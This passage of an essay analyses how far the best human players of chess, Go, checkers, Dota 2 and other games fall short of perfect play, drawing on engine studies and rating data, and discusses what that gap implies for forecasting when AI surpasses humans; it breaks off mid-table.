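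Humans came to these openings by widening their range of first moves, and AlphaZero by narrowing its own. In the 135 surviving games from before 1800 in one large database, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the variety of first moves was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, the equivalent number for top players was about 3.7. AlphaZero started by choosing evenly among all 20 legal first moves and narrowed to the equivalent of seven or eight. Some of that remaining variety came from randomness that its developers had added to keep its training games varied.

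A human move that differs from AlphaZero's isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers compared Black's preferred reply in the Ruy Lopez opening across four separate AlphaZero training runs. Two runs settled on a knight move and two on a pawn move, each with a preference of 85% or more. Since the same program can arrive at either reply, a human who picks one of them has probably lost nothing.

Beyond the opening, AlphaZero's play contained ideas that were new to the best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that led it to choose one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and another program could learn it from examples. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles.

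Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. The percentages match these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 25% to 46%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left a weakness near Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster agreed that the idea was clever.

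This is weaker evidence than the Go study. "Correct" means AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes before choosing another. All four saw the solutions between the two sets, so there was no comparison group, and the second set may just have been easier. Schut and colleagues also picked puzzles where humans and the program were likely to differ, so a score of 25% doesn't show how often grandmasters go wrong in an ordinary game. Still, it seems that players near the top of a game studied for centuries could learn something new from a few dozen examples.

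### Chess without opening study

Chess960 removes opening study and keeps the other rules almost unchanged. Before each game, the players shuffle the pieces behind the pawns, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colors, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements. The queen can take any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can take 10 different pairs of the five squares left after that. The king must stand between the rooks, so the last three squares are settled. That gives

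16 × 6 × 10 = 960

starting positions, too many to study in depth. Fischer proposed the game in 1996 to reduce the role of memory.

Chess960 works as a comparison only if its shuffled starting positions are about as hard as the standard one. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) evaluated all 960 with Stockfish. White had an average advantage of 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.28 in the standard position.

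Barthelemy also measured how hard it is to tell the best move from the second best over each side's first ten moves. Two equally good moves count as 1 bit of difficulty, a difference of a tenth of a pawn counts as 0.45 bits, and an obvious best move counts as close to 0. The totals ran from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, and standard chess was close to the average. Players took longer to move in positions with higher scores. The measure is an odd guide to error, though, because a choice between two equally good moves counts as difficult even though neither move is a mistake.

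So the standard position seems ordinary apart from the study people have put into it. An experiment could test this by having the same grandmasters play both games at the same speed, then comparing their average error over the first 15 moves and in later moves. A difference early in the game would show how much opening study helps. If the difference persisted, it would mean that unfamiliar starts do lasting damage to players' positions or leave them short of time.

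The available evidence is more anecdotal. In *chess 960 showdown in St. Louis*, the chess-engine developer Larry Kaufman used engines to check 45 Chess960 games from one event. In all but four, at least one side had a probably winning position at some point. On the last day, six of 15 games were drawn, and in five of those, one side had held a large advantage. That is a lot of missed wins for strong players, but we would need the same count from standard chess at the same speed to tell how many were due to the shuffled starting positions.

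Players can make mistakes on the first move. *The Best Starting Positions In Freestyle Chess*, which uses another name for the same game, describes a high-level game in which White began about 0.80 pawns ahead and lost nearly all of that advantage with the first move. A professional would never do that in standard chess, where the value of every reasonable first move is well known.

Some of these losses may be engine errors, because a search that stops too early could make a player appear to lose an advantage that never existed. Barthelemy found that Stockfish rated one position almost six pawns in White's favor after a shallow search, but a deeper search showed no advantage. Its evaluation of another position fell from 0.81 to about 0.5 as the search went from 30 plies to 40.

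### What a balance patch changes

A balance patch changes a video game somewhat as shuffling the pieces changes chess, but the change is less complete and happens repeatedly. Dota 2 and League of Legends both change about every two weeks. Most patches adjust numbers, such as the damage an ability does, how long a player waits before using it again, or what an item costs. Larger ones add characters and items or redraw the map.

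A small change to a game's numbers can change the right decision. Suppose an ability does 260 damage and an enemy has 1,000 health, so four uses kill the enemy. If a patch lowers the damage to 240, the kill takes five uses, and a player who attacks expecting four uses to be enough may lose the fight. The November 2026 update gave every Dota 2 hero 80 more base health, so any practiced attack that used to kill a hero with less than 80 damage to spare now leaves that hero alive.

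Players can find out quickly which characters a patch has made too strong. Dota 2 players had completed five billion matches by 2022, an average of about 1.5 million a day. With ten heroes per match and 117 to choose from, an average hero appears in about 130,000 matches a day, or 10,000 in about two hours. Over 10,000 matches, chance typically moves a hero's win rate by only half a percentage point, so a true win rate of 54% would stand out the same day. Players may take much longer to make good use of this information.

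A hero may win often at first because it is too powerful or because opponents haven't learned how to fight it, and its win rate changes as they learn. Once the rate settles, neither side is gaining on the other, but both could still be playing badly. Go openings, for example, had been settled in this sense for decades when AlphaGo arrived.

The game was patched several times during OpenAI Five's ten months of training, and the program's developers adapted it with a method they called surgery. When a new version of the game added information or choices, they enlarged the network so that it at first behaved exactly as before, then trained the new parts. When the rules changed, they could start with a small share of training games under the new version and raise it gradually, so the program had time to adapt before the old version was dropped.

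Berner and colleagues estimated that retraining from scratch after each of about twenty major changes to the game or the program would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. The program evidently retained most of what it had learned. Still, strategies left over from older versions may explain part of the 676-point lead of Rerun, which trained only on the final version. A strategy that is no longer the best after a patch can still win often enough for the program to keep using it. Rerun had other advantages too, so it is unknown how much of its lead comes from this.

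### A gap that stops shrinking

A made-up example shows how patches could keep a gap open. Suppose the best players start 1,000 rating points short of perfect play and study halves the gap every year, so that it shrinks to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its size in six months. Suppose also that a patch every six months adds 100 points to the gap, because it makes some of the players' knowledge outdated.

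| Years | Gap without patches | Gap just after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 671 |
| 2 | 250 | 506 |
| 5 | 31 | 362 |
| 10 | 1 | 342 |

The gap stops shrinking when six months of study removes exactly what one patch adds. If G is the gap just after a patch, then

G = G/√2 + 100

so G is about 341. By the next patch, study has brought it down to about 241, and the patch puts it back to 341. The gap goes on moving between those two values however long people play.

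Smaller, more frequent patches make little difference if they add the same total to the gap each year. Spreading the 200 points a year over 26 patches keeps the gap between about 285 and 292 points, close to the middle of the earlier range. The speed of learning matters much more. If players needed five years to halve the gap, it would settle between about 1,390 and 1,490 points, higher than where it started.

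No one has measured either number for a real game, and players don't learn everything at the same rate. At the pace that closed a third of the chess gap in 110 years, halving the gap takes about 160 to 230 years. If Dota 2 patches destroyed knowledge that took that long to rebuild, its professionals would play like beginners by now. They don't, so patches must mostly destroy knowledge that players can rebuild in weeks or months.

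The gap in a patched game can therefore be divided into two parts. The first comes from deep mistakes, which centuries of study only partly removed from chess and which would remain in Dota 2 even if Valve never patched it again. The second comes from playing with out-of-date knowledge. This second part is 241 to 341 points in the example, and the first could easily be larger.

A balance patch mainly reduces the value of knowledge tied to exact numbers and particular combinations, such as which heroes to pick together, what to buy first, and whether an attack will kill. Players keep their aim, timing, teamwork, habit of watching the map, and general judgment about when a lead is large enough to take a risk. Similarly, a chess player who switches to Chess960 can no longer rely on memorized openings but still knows how to win a rook ending.

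Patches can also narrow the gap. If Valve removes an item that everyone has been misusing, play gets closer to perfect even though the players have learned nothing new. A simpler map would leave fewer ways to make mistakes.

### Speedrunning a game that never changes

*Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released in 1985, is at the other extreme because the original cartridge never gets a patch. Speedrunners try to finish it as quickly as possible. Other enthusiasts build tool-assisted runs, choosing the button presses for each frame (about a sixtieth of a second) and redoing anything that could be faster. The best such run isn't proven to be perfect, but it is probably close, because the game is short and people have worked on it for decades.

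In September 2023, a runner known as Niftski set a human record of 4 minutes 54.631 seconds. The comparable tool-assisted time was 4:54.265, which is 0.366 seconds faster, or 22 frames, about 0.12% of the run.

The game checks whether to load the next level only once every 21 frames, so an error that slows a runner by a few frames often makes no difference to the final time. The last level is the only one where every frame counts. Before it, many slightly different runs are equally good, just as many different moves can hold a draw in chess.

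Stable rules only partly explain why the gap is so small. Speedrunners have used tools to work out the best route, so the remaining difficulty is mostly timing the button presses. They can also practice the same few minutes tens of thousands of times, because the enemies respond in the same way to the same inputs. In Go, however, an opponent can create a new position by move 21. Go's rules were just as stable from 1950 to 2016, but professionals' openings barely improved until they learned better moves from a program.

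## Whether complexity predicts the gap

One argument that experts in complex fields must be far from perfect begins with Go. The blogger Gavin Leech, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, builds it on a graph from Google DeepMind's paper about AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play. The graph shows how often the program's neural network would have picked the move a human professional played, which was about half the time at best. Leech reasons as follows:

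1. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human.
2. It would choose a different move from a top human about half the time.
3. So top humans make inferior moves at least half the time.
4. Go is unusually easy to learn, because it has few rules, gives fast and objective feedback, and suits intuition.
5. So humans should have mastered Go more fully than they have mastered more complex fields.
6. So experts in those fields should make inferior decisions at least half the time.

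### Disagreement and error

The first two steps are about different players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compared professional moves with the first choice of the neural network alone, without the search that the full program runs before each move. The network is much weaker without that search. In a larger version that DeepMind trained later, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Some of the disagreements are therefore probably the network's mistakes.

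Even among very strong players, disagreement is a poor sign of error. John Fairbairn's *Otake's masterpiece* finds that Go engines can disagree with each other as much as they disagree with professionals. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches KataGo's recommended move 37.5% of the time, more than any other professional. Leech's third step would therefore count at least 62.5% of Shin's moves as inferior. Yet in his last game against KataGo, Shin lost only 0.06 points per move relative to the program.

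A professional may also disagree with a Go engine without making a mistake. AlphaGo and its imitators maximize their chance of winning, so when they are ahead they often give away points that a professional might take. *SAI* (2019) tested this on a 9×9 board with Leela Zero, an open-source engine of this type, and a program trained to aim for high scores. Both beat the same weak opponent nearly every time. Two strong amateurs scored 20 of each program's wins and found that Leela Zero had won by an average of 6.3 points and the other program by 16.

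Professionals seem to lose something on many of their moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used an AI program to score nearly a million professional moves against the program's own choices. For winning players, the median loss was 1.66 on the study's scale and the mean was 3.43. A median above zero means the program rated its own move higher more than half the time, as Leech would expect. But the mean is about twice the median, so a minority of large errors account for much of the total. Some of the small losses may be noise in the program's estimates.

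Leech conceded in a March 2018 comment that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves. Suppose a player needs to make two exchanges, in either order. If the human starts with one and the engine would have started with the other, this counts as a disagreement, although both reach the same position a few moves later. Conversely, a player who chose a bad plan 20 moves ago might match the engine on every move since, because those moves are the best way to continue it.

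The fourth step is doubtful as well. Go gives objective feedback on a whole game, but a loss doesn't show which of more than a hundred moves caused it. Shin and colleagues found that professionals' openings barely improved from 1950 to 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Go is an excellent environment for learning openings.

An error rate from one field also can't be applied to another, because it depends on the number of options. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, while someone choosing between two options, one of them right, can be correct half the time by tossing a coin. It would be strange to conclude that experts facing such a choice do worse than chance because their field is more complex than Go.

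The argument therefore doesn't establish its 50% figure for Go or anything else. Its broader claim about Go is better supported, since even the strongest professional took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and probably needs about three stones against a perfect player.

### Harder positions within one game

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that complexity causes errors. It measures how much the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on each other. The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. They repeated this many times and combined the links into one number, called tension. A player can treat each fight separately when tension is low, but one move can affect several fights when it is high.

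In balanced positions, professionals' error rates rose steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulated, while engines' stayed low. Cerioli and colleagues counted only moves that lost three points or more, which excludes harmless differences in taste. Professionals also have less time left by the late middle game, which could explain part of the rise.

The study also found that tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals' opening moves improved over the same few years. Players who learned from programs therefore played more complicated positions and, at least in the opening, played them better. A measure that counted only errors would not detect the increase in complexity.

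Similarly, in the chess endgames in an earlier section, errors rose sharply as more of the available moves became blunders. In both games, humans do worse in difficult positions. But this doesn't mean that a game with more possible positions has more difficult ones.

### Large games with little to learn

Burgun's *Solvability In Games* gives the example of tic-tac-toe on a 200×200 board. Its 40,000 squares allow up to 3^40,000 (about 10^19,000) arrangements, far more than in Go. But if three in a row still wins, a child could learn to play the game perfectly in a minute. The first player places a cross, then another beside it with both ends open, and wins on the third turn because the opponent can block only one end.

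Most of the lines counted in a complexity figure for chess are also irrelevant to good players, because they include moves that nobody competent would make. If only three of the 35 or so moves per turn are worth considering, the number of lines falls from about 10^123 to 3^80, or about 10^38. That is still far too many to memorize, so the smaller number doesn't show that humans play chess well.

Dota 2 may be an even stronger case. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* compares its 20,000 "moves" with 40 in chess and 150 in Go, but most of those moves are small adjustments to a hero's position. One suggestion in the 2018 discussion of OpenAI Five was that difficult games like Dota 2 contain only a small number of realistic strategies, which a program can learn one by one. Ngo's guess of a few dozen patterns is a version of this idea. The number only has to be small relative to the program's enormous amount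 of practice, so it might be in the thousands. A human with a few years of practice could know most of a few dozen patterns but might miss many of several thousand.

Neither suggestion includes a count of the strategies. They show that a huge game could be easy to play nearly perfectly, but not that Dota 2 is such a game.

### Ladders of skill

A ladder of skill measures a game's complexity by what players can learn. The backgammon writer Bill Robertie describes one in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). Each player on it beats the next 75% of the time, from the world's best player down to a beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". Robertie gives 40 for Go, 14 for chess, 10 for Scrabble, and 8 each for backgammon, no-limit poker and checkers. He says he has no real experience of Go, Scrabble or checkers.

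Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, count the players in the longest chain where each beats the next at least 60% of the time. They list at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 10 for League of Legends and 8 for checkers. These figures seem to confirm that Go is far deeper than chess, but working through the chess figure shows a problem. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of

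D = 400 × log10(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70.4

rating points. The paper puts the best chess player 2,300 points above a beginner. This allows 2,300/70.4 ≈ 32.7 steps, or a chain of 33 players, about twice the 16 in the list. The 16 is much closer to what a 75% threshold gives. Each step is then about 191 points, and the chain has 13 players.

The same paper reports an estimate for Go, based on European ratings, that also has 13 players at the 75% threshold. Cauwet and colleagues convert this to about 35 at 60%. They think the estimate is somewhat low because it used only whole ranks. The famous difference between chess and Go nearly disappears when both games use the same threshold. Both have 13 levels at 75%, and at 60% chess has 33 and Go has about 35.

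These ladders end at the best human player, so they measure the range of human skill, not the gap between the best human and perfect play. In chess, the estimated gap of 750 to 1,150 points would add four to six steps of 191 points to the ladder. A player of Carlsen's strength would then be about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way from beginner to perfect play.

Like rating differences, ladders depend on luck and on the length of a contest, as *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* shows with two variants of chess. In deca-chess, the players play ten games and whoever wins more of them wins the match. In coin-chess, a three-sided coin gives the win to one player, gives it to the other, or tells them to play a normal game. If we ignore draws in the individual games, count a 5–5 match as half a win for each side and use the same 2,300-point range, the ladders are:

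| Game | Chess rating lead needed to win 60% | Players in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 70 | 33 |
| Deca-chess | 29 | 81 |
| Coin-chess | 241 | 10 |

All three games require the same knowledge of chess. Poker's very short ladder may therefore reflect luck more than how little there is to learn. Robertie tried to deal with this by comparing contests that last four or five hours, such as a 25-point backgammon match, but that choice is arbitrary too.

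*Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) suggests that researchers could pick a set of benchmark games and compare how players' performance grows with the resources they use, but leaves this to future work. The paper cites work on depth by Frank Lantz and colleagues.

### Hex boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones ran an experiment with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's complexity and hold nearly everything else fixed.

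Jones trained about 200 neural networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the method behind AlphaZero, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Each pair of versions trained on the same board size then played 1,024 games. Because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure every network's distance from it, which nobody can do for chess or Go.

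The computing needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board's side grew by one, so a 9×9 board took about 118,000 (7^6) times as much as a 3×3 board. The upper limit on the number of arrangements grew far more, by a factor of 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34, because the larger board has 72 more cells and each can be empty or hold either color. The network could ignore nearly all of that extra complexity, or handle it with what it had learned from other positions.

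For a player with a fixed amount of practice, though, a bigger board does mean a bigger gap. On the steep part of the learning curve, Jones's fit puts a network about 430 points further from perfect play for each increase in board size. Suppose a network has just enough training to play perfectly on a 6×6 board. With the same amount of training on larger boards, it would fall short by these amounts:

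| Board | Rating points below perfect play | Training needed to play perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0 | 1× |
| 7×7 | 430 | 7× |
| 8×8 | 860 | 49× |
| 9×9 | 1,290 | 343× |

Random play on a 9×9 board is about 2,000 points below perfect, so by then the network would have covered only about a third of the distance. (Jones's text says that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per board size, but the fitted value in the same paper is 270, which agrees better with the total of 2,000.)

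This is the best evidence that complexity widens the gap when everything else stays the same. However, it covers only one learning method in one game, and each network was trained from scratch. A person who had mastered the 6×6 board would bring much of that knowledge to the 7×7 board and might need far less than seven times the practice. Human players as a group can also respond to a harder game by studying it more, which the comparison in the table excludes.

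*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar work by Neumann and Gros on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. There too, playing strength rose steadily each time computing power was multiplied. Those experiments didn't vary board size, so they don't test whether complexity has the same effect in these games.

### Strategies that beat each other in circles

Ladders, Elo ratings and Jones's curves all rank players on a single scale, which doesn't work when strategies form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how common these cycles are.

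"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that large games contain very long circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, each player could use the stones on their own half of the board to spell out an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table of winners, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of winners, including one long circle. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of information, so Go has a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Ten minutes of Dota 2 has room for at least 36,000 bits, while tic-tac-toe has room for only 5.58, enough for 47 strategies.

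No human plays like this. Cauwet and colleagues use the same trick to build an exponentially long ladder of very weak players, by having the player with the higher number resign. They conclude that a game's depth means nothing until someone specifies which players count.

To find where circles occur among more sensible strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players per game, mostly by giving search programs different search depths and random settings. They found the group of strategies that an equilibrium player would mix between, set it aside, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many strategies are about equally good overall but have different strengths and weaknesses. The groups were largest at middle skill levels and small at the top and bottom, which gives the spinning-top shape in the paper's title. The test included Go only on a 3×3 board,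 so it is weak evidence about professional Go.

Human games have a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) drew on more than a billion online chess games and found that circles were most common at ratings around 1300 to 1700 and rarer among stronger players. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The peak in the chess data is where most of the players are, so the number of players may partly explain it.

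This is fairly good news for estimates of the gap, because they concern only the top of the scale. A ladder that starts with beginners also passes through the middle, where its length depends more on which players one chooses. But there are circles at the top too. Wang and colleagues trained a program that loses to amateurs but won more than half its games against a nearly superhuman KataGo.

Ratings can also mislead when no players beat each other in a circle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Elo formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. In a real game, A might beat C 61% or 95% of the time. The ratings would still rank the players correctly, but the gaps between them would be wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) that Elo can fail in this way even in some simple games where the better player is always clear.

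*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of a player to a pool can also quickly make Elo's predictions worse. This matters for Dota 2, where OpenAI's long chain of ratings consisted largely of successive versions of one program. The problem doesn't affect Rerun's lead over OpenAI Five, because those two programs played each other directly.

### The games compared

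The estimates from earlier sections use different units, and some are much firmer than others:

| Game | Positions | Serious study | Rules | Best estimate of the gap | Unit | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Over a century | Stable | About 1 in 13 games | Games with a result-changing error | Fair, but from one player's match against an imperfect program |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | Centuries, with about 170 years of rated matches | Stable | 750–1,150 | Elo points | Rough, because few games link humans and engines |
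| Go | 2 × 10^170 | Centuries | Stable | 25–32, or about three stones | Points on the board | Fair up to KataGo, weak beyond it |
| Dota 2 | No agreed count | Six years at the time of the test | Updated about every two weeks | At least 700 | Elo points | A minimum, for a restricted version in 2019 |

One rough way to compare games is by how often the best human would avoid losing to a perfect player. In checkers, judging by his errors against Chinook, Tinsley might have avoided losing in about 12 games out of 13. In chess, the estimated gap implies that the best human would draw between one game in 38 and one in 375.

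In Go, if a 13-point move is worth about 430 rating points, a gap of 25–32 points on the board would be worth about 830–1,060 rating points. The best human would then win about one even game in 120 to 450. The minimum gap in Dota 2 implies that a top team would win at most about one game in 57.

These conversions are crude. The checkers figure rests on the assumption that a perfect player would provoke no more errors than Chinook did. The Go figure is probably too high, since a stone is worth fewer rating points to players who make larger mistakes. Near perfect play, a tiny difference on the board can decide almost every game. In the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, a poster called zermelo imagines a Go player who is more than 1,000 rating points from perfect but less than one stone away, and says he would call that player close.

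The difficulty of individual decisions seems to explain the gap better than the number of positions does. The gap seems far larger in chess than in checkers but hardly larger in Go than in chess, although Go has about 10^125 times as many positions as chess. A checkers player has an average of 2.8 legal moves and, by looking ahead carefully, can examine most of the sensible ones. In chess and Go, there are usually several tempting moves, and the reason one is wrong may lie too far ahead for a human to see. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured the difficulty of decisions in the same way in all three games.

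The number of years people have studied a game predicts the gap even less well than complexity does. Chess players closed about a third of their gap to perfect play in 110 years, while Go professionals' openings did not improve for more than six decades and then improved within a few years of getting better programs to learn from. The quality of feedback probably matters more than the amount of time.

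This table can't show how stable rules affect the gap, because Dota 2 is the only game in it whose rules keep changing, and it also differs from the others in speed, teamwork and hidden information. Its figure of 700 is a minimum, so Dota 2 players aren't necessarily closer to perfect play than chess players, even though 700 is below the range for chess.

Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to make. Researchers could check experts' games in Othello. They could also have Go professionals play on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards with the same time per move, and use KataGo to calculate how many points they lose per move. The rules and players would stay the same, as in Jones's experiment, while the board size changed. Professionals have studied the full board far more than the smaller ones, so if they still lost more per move on the full board, its size would be the likely reason.

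## What the gap tells forecasters about when AI overtakes humans

Even if a forecaster in 1970 had known that the best chess players were about 1,000 rating points short of perfect play, they couldn't have worked out when a computer would beat those players. That depended on how strong computers already were and how fast they were improving.

Forecasts often confuse three quantities: how fast AI improves, the human range (the span of skill from a beginner or ordinary amateur to the best human), and the gap between the best human and perfect play.

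### Speed, range and room

Suppose a chess program is rated 1200, about the level of an ordinary amateur, and the best human is rated 2850. The program must gain 1,650 points to match the best human, which takes 33 years at 50 points a year or 33 weeks at 50 points a week. Whether perfect play is rated 2900 or 4000 doesn't affect either time.

Both speeds are realistic. The top rating on the Swedish computer chess list rose from 1631 in 1984 (*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*) to 2902 in 2006 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), a gain of about 58 points a year. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot improved much faster. According to *More on Dota 2* (2017), the version of 11 August 2017 won 60% of its games against the previous day's version, a gain of about 70 Elo points in one day.

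The gap does affect the date if progress slows as a program approaches perfect play. Suppose the program starts out gaining v points a year, and its speed then falls in proportion to its remaining distance from perfect play. If it starts D points below the best human, and perfect play is G points above the best human, the time it needs to catch up is

time = ((D + G)/v) × ln((D + G)/G)

With D = 1,650 and v = 50, this gives:

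| Gap above the best human | Years at a constant speed | Years if progress slows near perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 120 |
| 200 | 33 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 36 |

A small gap can therefore cause a long delay, but even here the rate of progress matters more. Raising the gap from 50 points to 1,000 cuts the time by a bit more than half, while speeding up progress from 50 points a year to 50 a week cuts it by a factor of 52.

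Chess programs kept improving about as fast after they passed humans. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source, so the first figure is rough.

### When the gap matters

If the gap is almost zero, AI can draw level with the best humans but can't pull far ahead. Checkers comes close to this. If Tinsley would have avoided losing to a perfect player in 12 games out of 13, as his errors against Chinook suggest, the perfect player would score

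(12/13) × 0.5 + 1/13 ≈ 0.54

against him, a lead of only about 27 Elo points. A program gaining 50 points a year would go from Tinsley's level to perfect play in about six months. A forecast of when AI will "beat" the best checkers player then depends mostly on whether a drawn match counts.

A game can also leave little room for improvement in one skill and plenty in others. In Dota 2, players earn gold by landing the killing blow on computer-controlled soldiers. OpenAI estimated that its one-on-one bot, playing without an opponent, could land about 97 of a possible 101 killing blows in ten minutes. Any large improvement after that had to come from other parts of the game.

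When human play is far from perfect, an AI can beat humans without playing well. Suppose a human loses 10 points of value per game through bad strategy and 10 through careless execution, while a program loses 15 through strategy and 2 through execution. The program wins despite its worse strategy, because it loses 17 points in total and the human loses 20. If the human lost only 1 point in each way, the program would have to be nearly perfect at both to win.

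The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a line of play that Stockfish recommended and evaluated as winning because of its extra material. The line led to a draw, yet Stockfish still beats every human easily. So a program's obvious mistakes are weak evidence that humans will keep beating it, unless humans can steer the game toward those mistakes.

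People can sometimes beat a stronger program by learning its weaknesses. In 1995, the Go program HandTalk beat two of three strong young players who gave it a 13-stone head start, according to computer-go.info, which lists Go matches between humans and programs. Three years later, an amateur much weaker than those players gave HandTalk 20 stones and won, after playing many games to learn its weaknesses. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one used in 1995.

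A large gap also leaves room for AI to keep improving after it passes humans. In May 2017, a version of AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human Go player. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against that one, a lead of about 363 Elo points (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

### A lower bar in young fields

If people haven't studied a field much, its best practitioners may be easier for AI to overtake than the field's complexity suggests. On Regan's scale, chess title contenders before 1900 averaged about 500 points lower than those since 1972. A program gaining 50 points a year would have passed the earlier group about ten years sooner, even though the rules and the rating of perfect play were the same for both groups.

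A team of professionals is easier for an AI to overtake just after a balance patch than after a decade of unchanged rules. But complexity can slow the AI down too, as it did in Jones's Hex experiments. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether complexity slows the AI or the humans more.

Humans also improve while AI is catching up, partly by learning from it. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs. But human improvement makes little difference to when AI overtakes humans, because top players' intrinsic ratings rose by about 25 points per decade in the twentieth century, while programs gained about 50 points per year.

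### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level to the top of the human range in several games. The checkers dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020), and the StarCraft dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020).

| Game | Beginner level | Top of the human range | Years taken | Later progress |
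|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Solved 13 years later |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Still improving in 2020 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | December 2018, high professional level only | About 21 | Still improving in 2020 |

The choice of end date affects these figures. Counting to Deep Blue's win in 1997 would cut the chess figure to 40 years. AI Impacts chose 2006 because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. For StarCraft, Korzekwa used AlphaStar's 5–0 win over the professional player MaNa. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so AI overtook the best human players some time after that match.

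The date when AI overtakes humans also depends on what the program is allowed to do. Korzekwa, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), largely agrees with critics who thought AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human.

OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot crossed most of the human range in about two months:

| Date in 2017 | Result | Share of players rated below the opponent |
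|---|---|---|
| Early June | Beat a tester rated 1,500 | 15% |
| 30 June | Won most games against a tester rated 3,000 | 58% |
| 8 July | Barely won a first game against a tester rated 7,500 | 99.99% |
| 10 August | Beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 | Over 99.99% |

In May, the tester rated 1,500 had said that he was improving faster than the bot. These ratings are only a rough guide to one-on-one skill, because players earn them mostly in team games.

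The 49 years for chess include decades in which small teams wrote evaluation rules by hand and waited for computers to get faster. OpenAI started on Dota 2 with modern neural networks, self-play and plenty of computing power. The contrast between 49 years and two months therefore doesn't mean that Dota 2 has a narrower range of human skill or less room for improvement above it. A forecaster today should expect a project like OpenAI's wherever a program can practice cheaply and someone is willing to pay for it.

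### Forecasts for Go, StarCraft and Dota 2

In a May 2014 *Wired* article about Go as the game computers still couldn't win, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like making predictions. Oremus (2016) recalled the article in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* less than two years later, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional. Coulom's guess was about eight years too late, but Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had predicted a similar wait in 2007 and was nearly right.

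Coulom's guess was reasonable given the trend. The results on computer-go.info show how the head start that programs needed to beat professionals changed:

| Date | Program's head start | Result |
|---|---|---|
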